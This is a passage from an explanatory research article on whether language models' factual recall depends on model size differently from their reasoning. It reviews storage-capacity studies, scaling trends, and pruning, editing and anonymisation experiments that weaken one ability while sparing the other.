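Size is harder to account for, because it probably affects recall and reasoning by different amounts. Jackson and colleagues found that open models with more weights had clearly higher AA-Omniscience accuracy on average, and Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size. If larger models store more facts and reason better, recall and reasoning will correlate even if neither contributes to the other.

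The partial correlation estimates how strongly two things are related among cases that are equal on a third. For recall (a), reasoning (b) and size (s), it is

r(a,b given s) = [r(a,b) − r(a,s) × r(b,s)] / √([1 − r(a,s)²] × [1 − r(b,s)²])

If, for example, recall correlates with reasoning at 0.7 and with size at 0.9, and reasoning correlates with size at 0.7, the numerator is 0.7 − 0.63 = 0.07, the denominator is about 0.31, and the partial correlation is about 0.22. The correlation between recall and reasoning would then be strong across all models but weak among models of the same size. Differences in recall would account for only about 5% of the variance in reasoning that size leaves unexplained.

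But the answer changes a lot with the inputs. The overall correlation between recall and reasoning is still 0.7 in every row of this table.

| Recall with size | Reasoning with size | Recall with reasoning, at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

If reasoning depends only moderately on size, as it might now that developers train small models to reason well, most of the correlation between recall and reasoning remains after controlling for size, so size can't be the main reason for it. Ilić and Gignac's correlation of 0.54 between size and general ability would leave a partial correlation of about 0.58, if the other two values were right. The fact that large models know more is therefore not enough to dismiss the correlation. That would require measuring all three relationships on the same models,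 but the developers of the leading closed models rarely publish model sizes.

Controlling for model size can also hide a real link between recall and reasoning. Extra weights might raise a single general ability that improves both. Models of equal size would then differ little in that ability, so the partial correlation between recall and reasoning could be low. It could also be low because size helps recall and reasoning through separate mechanisms. Correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations. A developer would need to add weights, change nothing else, and test whether recall keeps improving after reasoning has levelled off.

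## Why does recall depend on model size more than reasoning does?

Recall depends heavily on size because a model has to store each arbitrary fact separately, whereas it can use a single procedure to answer any number of questions. Several teams have tested this explanation by training models that differ mainly in size, training text or architecture.

### What a fact costs to store

Information theory measures storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. Suppose a museum could have opened in any of 500 equally likely years. To recall the exact year, a model must store log₂ 500, or about 9, bits that a model without this fact lacks. If all museums of that kind opened in the last 150 years, the year takes only about 7 bits. Reasoning can't reduce this to zero, because the year can't be deduced from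 the other facts the model stores.

Arithmetic differs from factual recall because a model can work out the answers from a rule. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a table of all the answers at 20 bits each would need about 16 million bits. The rule for long multiplication fits on a page and also works for numbers outside the table. A model that learns the rule doesn't need the table, and a developer who finds a better way to teach the rule may get the same skill from a smaller model.

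This is why, on the separable-skill view, recall should depend more than reasoning on the number of weights. Much real knowledge is less arbitrary than a random year but less rule-based than long multiplication, so the contrast should be sharpest for the most arbitrary facts.

### How many bits a weight can hold

To measure a model's capacity, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training text contains, and they can't know this for text from the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They drew the values at random from fixed lists, such as 300 universities and 67,200 possible birth dates.

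Based on the lengths of those lists, one person's details take about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name. The place of work adds almost nothing to this total because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model can store the headquarters of the 263 employers once and derive each person's place of work, so even in a dataset of facts, the part that follows a rule takes almost no storage.

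Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model needed to store to predict the details as well as it did. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and shapes, provided each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of somewhat fewer than 4 million invented people.

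Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure by a different route. They treat memorisation as compression. A string with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to write down under an efficient code, so a model that has memorised the string, and therefore gives it a high probability, shortens the code. The saving, compared with a reference model that knows only the general pattern of the data, is the number of bits memorised:

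bits memorised = log₂(1/p_reference) − log₂(1/p_best)

Here p_best is the larger of the two models' probabilities. If a random string takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 30 bits when the trained model is also available, the trained model has memorised 70 bits of it.

Completely random strings have no pattern to learn, so everything a model stores about them is memorisation. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the set of random strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The limit therefore depends mostly on the number of weights, at least at those levels of precision.

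*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* (2026) reports a third, much lower estimate of about 0.8 bits per parameter, obtained by testing a different family of small transformers (the usual design of language model) on random labels. The constant clearly depends on the set-up, so multiplying a commercial model's parameter count by 2 or 3.6 can't be expected to give an accurate estimate of how much it stores. In all three studies, though, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the storage argument relies only on that relationship.

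When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those memories with general patterns. So memorisation and generalisation compete for the same weights, which complicates the idea that recall and reasoning are separate. Limited capacity may be part of why a model generalises.

### How many founding years would fit?

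At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A founding year takes 9 bits, so a model that stored nothing else could hold about 1.6 billion of them.

Real models of this size constantly fail to recall founding years, so the calculation must leave out a great deal. The weights also have to store grammar, programming languages and everything else the model can do. The model needs bits to recognise each museum as well, so that it can attach the year to the right one. The largest omission is how the model learned the facts. This table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements to the same 7 billion parameters.

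| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Founding years that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | about 1.6 billion |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | about 780 million |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times, weights later compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | about 540 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times, among seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | about 39 million |

The last row most resembles real training, since most text on the web contains few facts worth storing. Junk text cut capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold by putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia. Two models of the same size could therefore differ a lot in recall because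 one developer prepared the training text better.

### The densing law

Meanwhile, many other abilities have been fitting into smaller and smaller models. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

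Xiao and colleagues built the reference curve by training six small models, the largest with about 0.8 billion parameters, and working out how prediction error on benchmark answers falls with size. They then used well-trained open models to convert that error into benchmark scores. They applied the curve to 29 open models released since 2023 and found that the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, has about 35% as many parameters as Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, but matched or beat it. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later version of the law, which covers models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

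Some of this improvement may reflect more training. Effective size is calculated using a reference model assumed to have trained on one trillion tokens, but developers now train small models on far more. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Such a model will look dense even if its developer found no better method.

Xiao and colleagues based their law on two tests of programming, one of mathematics, one of difficult logic problems, and MMLU. Only MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and its exam questions cover facts that are fairly common in text. Their results therefore don't show whether ever smaller models can also store obscure facts.

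### Obscure facts and the size of the model

Li (2026) tried to answer that question in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. (This is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. For example, models must give the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth, and the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the seventh.

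GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It was little use for the hard ones because a model can't write questions about facts it can't recall. Li took the hard questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. The answer to a question about a computer scientist must give the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. The second detail catches models that guess a popular subfield.

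Li assigned the tiers with six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. Li also discarded about 15% of candidate questions because a weaker landmark got them right and a stronger one got them wrong. This removes many ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions that large models know and small ones don't. Some of the relationship between size and score therefore comes from how Li built the test.

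Across 93 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the relationship was very close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

By this formula, a model with 10 billion parameters should answer about 40% of the questions, one with 100 billion about 56%, and one with a trillion about 72%. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from its accuracy, the estimate was typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

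Models must grow tenfold to gain 16 points because people write about a few facts very often and a huge number hardly at all, so recalling progressively rarer facts requires much bigger models. Tenfold growth added about 7 points on the first tier, where nearly every model already did well, 30 points on the fourth, and only 2 on the seventh, where nearly every model did badly.

However, some facts about famous subjects rarely appear in text. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always name it but seldom say when it opened. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Founding years were easier for journals than their prominence would suggest, and much harder for towns. A missed date for a well-known town is therefore weaker evidence that a model is small than the town's fame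 implies.

### Has recall improved at a fixed size?

Li then added release date to the analysis, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + β₂ × months

The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain in accuracy for models of equal size. It should be well above zero if the densing law applies to obscure facts. In these data β₁ was 0.149, so doubling a model's effective size should add 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.045, to its accuracy. If effective size doubles every 3.5 months, accuracy should rise by about 0.0129 a month.

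The estimate was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Over the whole period, the densing law predicts a gain of about 42 percentage points at a fixed size, but the data suggest about 4.

Li concludes that factual capacity doesn't compress, which is slightly stronger than the interval allows. The interval includes a gain of 0.0033 a month, at which the model size needed for a given level of recall would halve about every 14 months. The result does rule out recall improving at anything close to the pace of the densing law. It doesn't refute the law for the benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, which mostly tested things other than recall.

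Li repeated the analysis with scores that developers had published for other benchmarks. The gain per month is again for models of equal size.

| Test | Open models | R² with log size | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

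SimpleQA is the most useful comparison because OpenAI didn't use Li's landmarks to choose its questions. Its scores are also strongly related to model size and, at a given size, have barely changed over time, though the data cover only ten models. On GPQA Diamond, which needs much more reasoning, models of a given size gained about 24 points a year. The two MMLU tests fall in between, as expected for exams that mix reasoning with fairly common knowledge.

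### What an outside check changed

The first version of Li's study became known for its estimates of the undisclosed sizes of closed models, which Li made by running the formula backwards. Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers re-ran the code and found serious problems with these estimates.

The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. According to the text, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This mostly helped small models, which often guessed wrongly on the hard tiers. The smaller gap between small and large models flattened the fitted line, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. The pair also flagged 131 questions, about 9% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about researchers who shared a name with someone else. Correcting both problems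 cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The pair didn't trust that figure either, because it changed so much with the method.

The flat trend over time was far more robust. The pair controlled for differences between companies and between model families, removed the landmark models, and scored with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero in every check.

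In a public reply, the author accepted the criticisms. He said that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that he had known the work was premature. He also said the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and reference models.

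All the figures in the previous two parts come from the revised version. It does not penalize wrong answers, which makes the dispute about the floor irrelevant, and it leaves out 89 questions that a new automatic check flagged. It also reports size ranges for closed models, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

The new accuracy score falls when a model declines more questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, down from 74% for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. If newer open models also decline more often, the revised analysis could miss a real improvement in what they have stored. But the first version, which scored a refusal above a wrong answer, also found no improvement over time, so more frequent refusals alone probably don't explain the flat trend.

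### More weights or more text?

Finished models differ in many ways besides size and date, so a controlled experiment is better evidence about what each ability depends on. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) ran one, fixing the amount of computation and varying how they divided it between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

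The team did this for nine budgets, with models from 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on 19 datasets of knowledge questions and programming tasks. Then they compared the best split for each skill with the split that Meta's researchers had found best for predicting text in general. Compared with Meta's split, knowledge questions needed a larger model and less text, while programming needed a smaller model and more text.

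Roberts and colleagues formed their hypothesis on one group of datasets and checked it on another to avoid mistaking noise for a real pattern. The pattern held in both groups. The check is stronger for programming, where the second group contained mostly new tests, than for knowledge, where it contained other questions from the same four tests.

The result might also have come from the training mix, which was 58% fact-rich text and only 20% code. To test this, the team varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and the share of fact-rich text from 22% to 85%. Increasing the share of code increased the best model size for programming, and increasing the share of fact-rich text did the same for knowledge. But when the two shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for knowledge. The best sizes matched only when there was about twice as much code as fact-rich text.

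Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. Consistent with this, tests that covered many programming languages favoured larger models than tests of Python alone, perhaps because a rarely used language is more like a list of facts to a small model. The researchers didn't design the study to test that idea, and they had enough compute to vary the data mix only at the smallest budget.

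Programming is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. These models predicted code without the long reasoning training that developers now add after initial training. The study shows that two skills can need different model sizes and amounts of text under the same budget, but it doesn't show how large a model must be to reason well after modern training.

### Adding experts

A developer can also add weights without adding much computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters are all its weights, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. If recall depends mainly on storage, it should depend on total parameters.

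*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on two artificial tasks, memorising a phone book and finding the shortest path between two points in a network. On the phone book, mixture-of-experts models matched ordinary models with the same total parameters while using far fewer parameters for each token. On the shortest-path task, adding experts didn't help, but making an ordinary model wider did.

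A similar contrast appeared after training on 65 billion tokens of real text. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched ordinary models with the same total number of parameters on closed-book questions about the world, but did worse on common-sense reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models trained on mathematical text also did worse than ordinary ones on mathematics.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that, for one simple graph problem, a single-layer model that is too narrow will fail however many experts it has. This is essentially because each token passes through only a few experts, so adding more doesn't increase how much information the model can combine. The proof explains the 2024 results, but it doesn't cover models with many layers that write out their reasoning step by step, so it provides little evidence about whether today's much larger mixture-of-experts models can reason.

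The finding about storage has held up better. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary ones, although they used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because active parameters in the first version's data mostly lay between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range by itself lowers the share of variation they can account for. Still, all three results suggest that recall depends more on total parameters than on active ones, and Jelassi and colleagues' result comes from a controlled comparison.

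### What recall then says about reasoning

These experiments show that recall and reasoning need different resources, so a developer can improve one much more than the other. Recall can still be evidence about reasoning, because a developer with more computing power usually improves both. Researchers can also test whether the two need different resources by removing weights from a finished model.

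Model size alone could produce a substantial correlation between recall and reasoning. Across the 30 open models with GPQA Diamond scores, Li found that log size correlated with recall at about 0.95 and with GPQA at about 0.72. If size were the only thing connecting the two abilities, they would still correlate at 0.95 × 0.72, or about 0.69, and the partial correlation controlling for size would be zero. Li doesn't report the actual correlation between recall and GPQA, so we can't tell from these figures whether anything besides size connects them. A correlation of 0.69 would still be somewhat useful for roughly ranking models on one ability by their scores on the other.

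A ranking by recall gets much worse when the models come from different years. By Li's estimates, two 33-billion-parameter models released a year apart would differ by about 24 points on GPQA Diamond but by less than 2 on recall. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, both scored 69% on Li's recall test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from 2023, scored 62%, while o3-mini, the small reasoning model that did so well in the mathematics competition, scored 53%. Ranking these four by recall would put o3-mini last, although refusals may have lowered the newer models' scores.

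## Can recall be weakened while reasoning is left intact?

Researchers have weakened recall in small models, in one case to almost nothing, while scores on reading and simple logic barely fell or rose. But arithmetic often gets worse along with recall, and other kinds of damage to a model hurt mathematics far more than recall. Recall of stored facts is therefore only partly separable from reasoning.

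### What a dissociation can show

Testing one model before and after damaging it rules out differences in size, training text or budget, which can explain a correlation across models. A single dissociation is a result in which the damage lowers one ability and spares another. It is weaker evidence that the abilities are separate than it looks, because one task may need more of a shared resource. Suppose a recall test needs 90% of a shared pool of capacity and a logic test needs 50%. Removing 30% of the pool would make the model fail the recall test and pass the logic test, even though there is only one underlying ability.

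A double dissociation requires two kinds of damage, one that lowers recall but spares logic and another that does the reverse. A single shared pool of capacity can't explain both results. If the first kind of damage lowers only recall because recall needs more capacity, then a model that can still recall facts should also have enough capacity for logic. Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the two abilities are wholly separate, because they could share most of the network and each depend on one small part that the other doesn't use.

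### Finding the weights that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used a property called loss curvature to try to remove memorised text from a model without specifying which text to remove.

A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token of a text. A "direction" is a fixed recipe for changing the model's weights, such as raising one weight by two units, lowering another by one, and leaving the rest alone. A small step in a direction usually raises a trained model's loss. The direction is sharply curved if the loss rises a lot, and flat if it hardly changes. The model's predictions on that text don't depend much on a flat direction.

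Earlier research linked memorised examples with sharp curvature in the loss. If a model has memorised a passage, a slight change to the right weights stops it from reproducing that passage. But each passage depends on its own directions in weight space, so when the loss is averaged over a lot of text, its curvature along those directions is low.

In an invented example with 1,000 passages, a step along direction A raises the error by 1 on 800 of them, while a step along direction B raises it by 100 on one passage and doesn't change it on the others. The average rise is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. Averaging therefore makes A look curved, because many passages share it, and makes B look flat, even though one passage depends heavily on it.

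A model has far too many directions to test one by one, so Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation known as K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix they edited, they recorded the signals going in and how strongly the loss depended on the signals coming out. They then broke both sets of records into separate patterns. Each pairing of an incoming pattern with an outgoing one is a direction in the matrix, and its estimated curvature is a product:

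curvature = average strength of the incoming pattern × average sensitivity of the loss to the outgoing pattern

Both averages cover all the text, so a pairing that only a few inputs use gets a low value. The team ranked the pairings, kept the top ones that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They chose the layers and the threshold by checking how well the edit suppressed known memorised passages while keeping the model usable.

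### What survived the edit

The edit removed nearly all of the recitation and some of the recall, but almost none of the logic.

| Ability | Share of original score kept | One test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Evaluating true/false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Open-book answering | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book recall | 74–86% | TriviaQA without it: 78.0% to 64.8% |
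| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Passages from the training text: 99.9% to 3.4% |

The model lost about 17% of its TriviaQA score when it had to answer from memory and about 5% when it had the article. It could evidently still understand most of the questions, so the missing answers were mostly failures of recall.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so recall could have fallen because the whole model was worse. Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with another method, trained to erase a particular set of passages. That method harmed text prediction slightly more, yet TriviaQA accuracy fell only to 76.6%, so a general decline in quality can't easily explain the edit's larger effect on recall. They also found that performance tended to fall more on tasks that relied more on the flat directions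 the edit removed.

Some of the evidence on logic is weak because the model was already bad at the tasks. On tracking seven shuffled objects, its score went from 15.2% to 16.8%, but guessing would score about 14%, so there was little room for it to fall. Working out the order of three objects from clues is a better test because the model started well above the 33% expected from guessing. Its score there rose from 56.4% to 60.8%. Both tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 short reasoning tasks. The average score across the set fell by 2.4 points, and two tasks, multi-step arithmetic and counting objects, account for about 60% of that fall.

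For example, one GSM8K problem is to find the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and it wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160, as the original model had. But it gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic is hard to fit into any simple division between facts and reasoning. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, in which case losing them would be a kind of recall failure. But they also say that the flat directions may contain precise machinery for calculation that few inputs use. If so, the edit removes whatever is specialised, whether it is a fact or a procedure.

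The loss varied widely across a test of 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by up to 78% of its original level. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training text. Still, the results suggest that the average loss on closed-book tests understates the damage to rare facts.

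### Removing weights altogether

An older, cruder experiment separated recall from the use of text in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six open models with up to 33 billion parameters by setting a share of their weights to zero. They measured how much they could prune before average accuracy on a task fell by more than 5% of its original level.

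For closed-book questions, the limit on pruning was 30% of the weights on one test and 40% on another. It was 50–60% when the prompt contained the evidence, and 70% when the model had to give a made-up answer from the prompt that contradicted the real one. Forgetting the real answer may help with that last task, and one pruned model improved on it by 9.7%.

Jin and colleagues also gave the models 32 labeled lists of four numbers and asked for the label of a new list. A hidden rule produced the labels, so knowledge of the world didn't help. The models tolerated pruning of 60–70%. Because the task might have been too easy to show damage, the researchers then made the rule much harder to learn, and got the same result.

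Models trained at different sizes behaved much like pruned ones. In one family, going from 30 billion to 13 billion parameters reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but on open-book questions even the 6.7-billion-parameter model lost no more than 5%. Jin and colleagues guessed that each independent fact needs its own storage, whereas one compact procedure can serve many tasks. The later work on storage limits supports this idea. The experiment by Jin and colleagues provides little evidence about long reasoning, though, because the 2023 models weren't trained for it.

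Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, repeated the test on models trained to reason. The table gives their results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several facts, which the model had to answer without being given any documents. FOLIO tests formal logic.

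| Weights removed | MuSiQue, closed-book | AIME mathematics | FOLIO | Ordering events in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Between 30% and 40% pruning, the model lost more than half of its MuSiQue score but solved only two fewer of the 30 AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning, but they also point out that the models collapsed sooner on harder tests. MuSiQue was clearly very hard for this model, which scored 13% at the start, and its performance collapsed next on competition mathematics, well before the easier logic. The shared-pool explanation would predict the same order. MuSiQue also requires reasoning, so it isn't a pure test of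 recall.

### Training a model without names

A developer can also keep facts out of a model from the start, rather than damage a finished one. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to find the names of people, places, organisations, products and events in the training text and replace them with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in…" might become "PERSON74 was born in…". The placeholder stays the same within a document, so the model can still follow who did what. PERSON74 may be someone else in the next document, so the model can't build up facts about any one person.

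Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymised version. In a 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the model trained on the original text scored 34.7% when answering from memory on LAMA, a test of simple facts, while the model trained on anonymised text scored 3.9%. When the prompt included the relevant text, the anonymised model did better, at 48.5% against 43.2%. It also scored about 5 points higher on each of three tests of common-sense reasoning.

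Average closed-book accuracy fell as more of the detected names were replaced, from 34.1% with none replaced to 20.9% with half, 9.0% with three quarters and 2.9% with all of them. Common-sense accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.8% over the same steps. Hiding an equal number of random words instead cut closed-book accuracy only to 28.7%, so the large drop came from losing the names rather than from losing text in general.

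Cohen and colleagues report the same 2.9% when they left the real names in the test questions, so the models do seem to have learned very little about the people and places named. This check matters because the team normally anonymised the questions too, and nobody could say where PERSON74 was born without more information.

The gains in reasoning deserve more caution. Two of the three common-sense tests offer only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the ordinary model scored only 61.8% on one of them. The team also trained every model further on practice questions from each test, and reported no tests of mathematics or programming. The figures aren't entirely consistent either. An anonymised model scores 69.2% on one common-sense test in a follow-up experiment, but no model scores above 48.3% on it in the main results. It seems safer to conclude that removing names did no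 obvious harm to simple reasoning than that it helped.

These models also have more knowledge than the word "knowledgeless" implies. The anonymised text still includes the facts that water boils, that companies have chief executives and that wars have causes. The experiment removes facts about particular named things, which most SimpleQA questions are about, but keeps general concepts.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) tested a design that puts many of the facts in a separate part of the model. When that part was switched off, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to 81–93%. The researchers concentrated on these two kinds of test because switching off a part the model normally uses adds noise to more complicated tasks, so the result tells us little about reasoning.

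### Damaging reasoning and sparing recall

Several studies have found the opposite pattern, with reasoning more fragile than knowledge. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared ways of shrinking models on more than 40 datasets. After half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B were pruned with one method, the model kept 84% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

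Much of that contrast comes from the test format. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so even a model that had forgotten everything would keep part of its score by guessing. On MMLU, the score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, about two thirds of the original. But guessing alone would score 25%, and the model kept only about 43% of its original margin above that. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, and the model kept 25% of its original score there. Reasoning still suffered more, but the gap is much smaller after correcting for guessing.

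The length of an answer also affects how much damage lowers a score. A factual answer may take a few tokens, while a solution to a mathematics problem can take thousands, and one uncorrected error can make it wrong. If each step is still 99% likely to be right after the damage, a chain of 200 independent steps will be entirely right only about 13% of the time. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its results on mixture-of-experts models. With mild cuts to the number of experts used per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost slightly more on knowledge questions than on mathematics and code. With severe cuts, it kept 60.4% of its knowledge score but only 13.5% of its score on mathematics and code. The same kind of damage can therefore appear to target either recall or reasoning, depending on how severe it is.

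Sometimes a damaged model doesn't reach an answer. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model that kept only 64 of the 256 experts in each layer. Its reasoning repeated the same text until it hit the length limit. A benchmark would count this as a wrong answer, but we can't tell from that result whether the model could still carry out the individual steps.

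Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, avoided the multiple-choice problem by using TriviaQA. They switched off one layer at a time in two families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family had one or two critical layers, and switching off one of them cut mathematics scores by 60–80%, while the largest drop on TriviaQA was only 10–30%. The pattern was similar in versions with and without reasoning training.

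This result and Goodfire's don't form a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. Goodfire's edit also hurt mathematics, more than it hurt recall. Logic without numbers survived the edit, but Nepal and colleagues didn't test that kind of reasoning. Their critical layers may also matter mainly for calculation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing middle layers damaged simple arithmetic even when the model didn't have to write out any reasoning. Together, the Goodfire and Nepal results show that arithmetic is fragile, but they don't establish whether reasoning in general can fail while recall survives.

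*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) provides better evidence, testing in one study whether recall and reasoning can each be weakened without the other. The researchers identified parts of the network that were especially active during factual recall or during language puzzles and then disabled them.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
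| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is a double dissociation, which a single shared pool of capacity can't easily explain. But the effects are modest, since most of each ability remained after the parts tied to it were disabled. The puzzles also differ from the factual questions in wording and format, so some of the disabled parts may handle a type of question rather than recall or reasoning.

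### When reasoning needs the facts

Losing facts may impair expert reasoning even if simple logic survives. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) gives an example from a pruned version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model had to find the potential energy of an electric charge near a grounded metal sphere. The standard method replaces the sphere with an imaginary "image" charge and calculates the energy between the two charges. The correct answer is half of that, because the image charge changes as the real one moves. The pruned model set up the method correctly but left out the factor of one half.

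The researchers think the model kept its technique but lost a piece of physics. That is plausible, but a model that reasoned better might have derived the factor without remembering it. One example isn't enough to tell which ability failed, but it shows how missing knowledge could turn otherwise sound reasoning into a wrong answer on a test such as GPQA Diamond.

The missing knowledge in this case is a general principle that applies to many problems, unlike the founding year of a museum. Goodfire's edit and the anonymised training text left most of this general knowledge intact, which may be why simple reasoning held up so well. Pruning is less selective and can remove both kinds of knowledge. The case for treating recall as a separate skill is therefore much stronger for facts about particular people, places and companies than for the concepts of a field.

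## Does reasoning help a model recall what it has stored?

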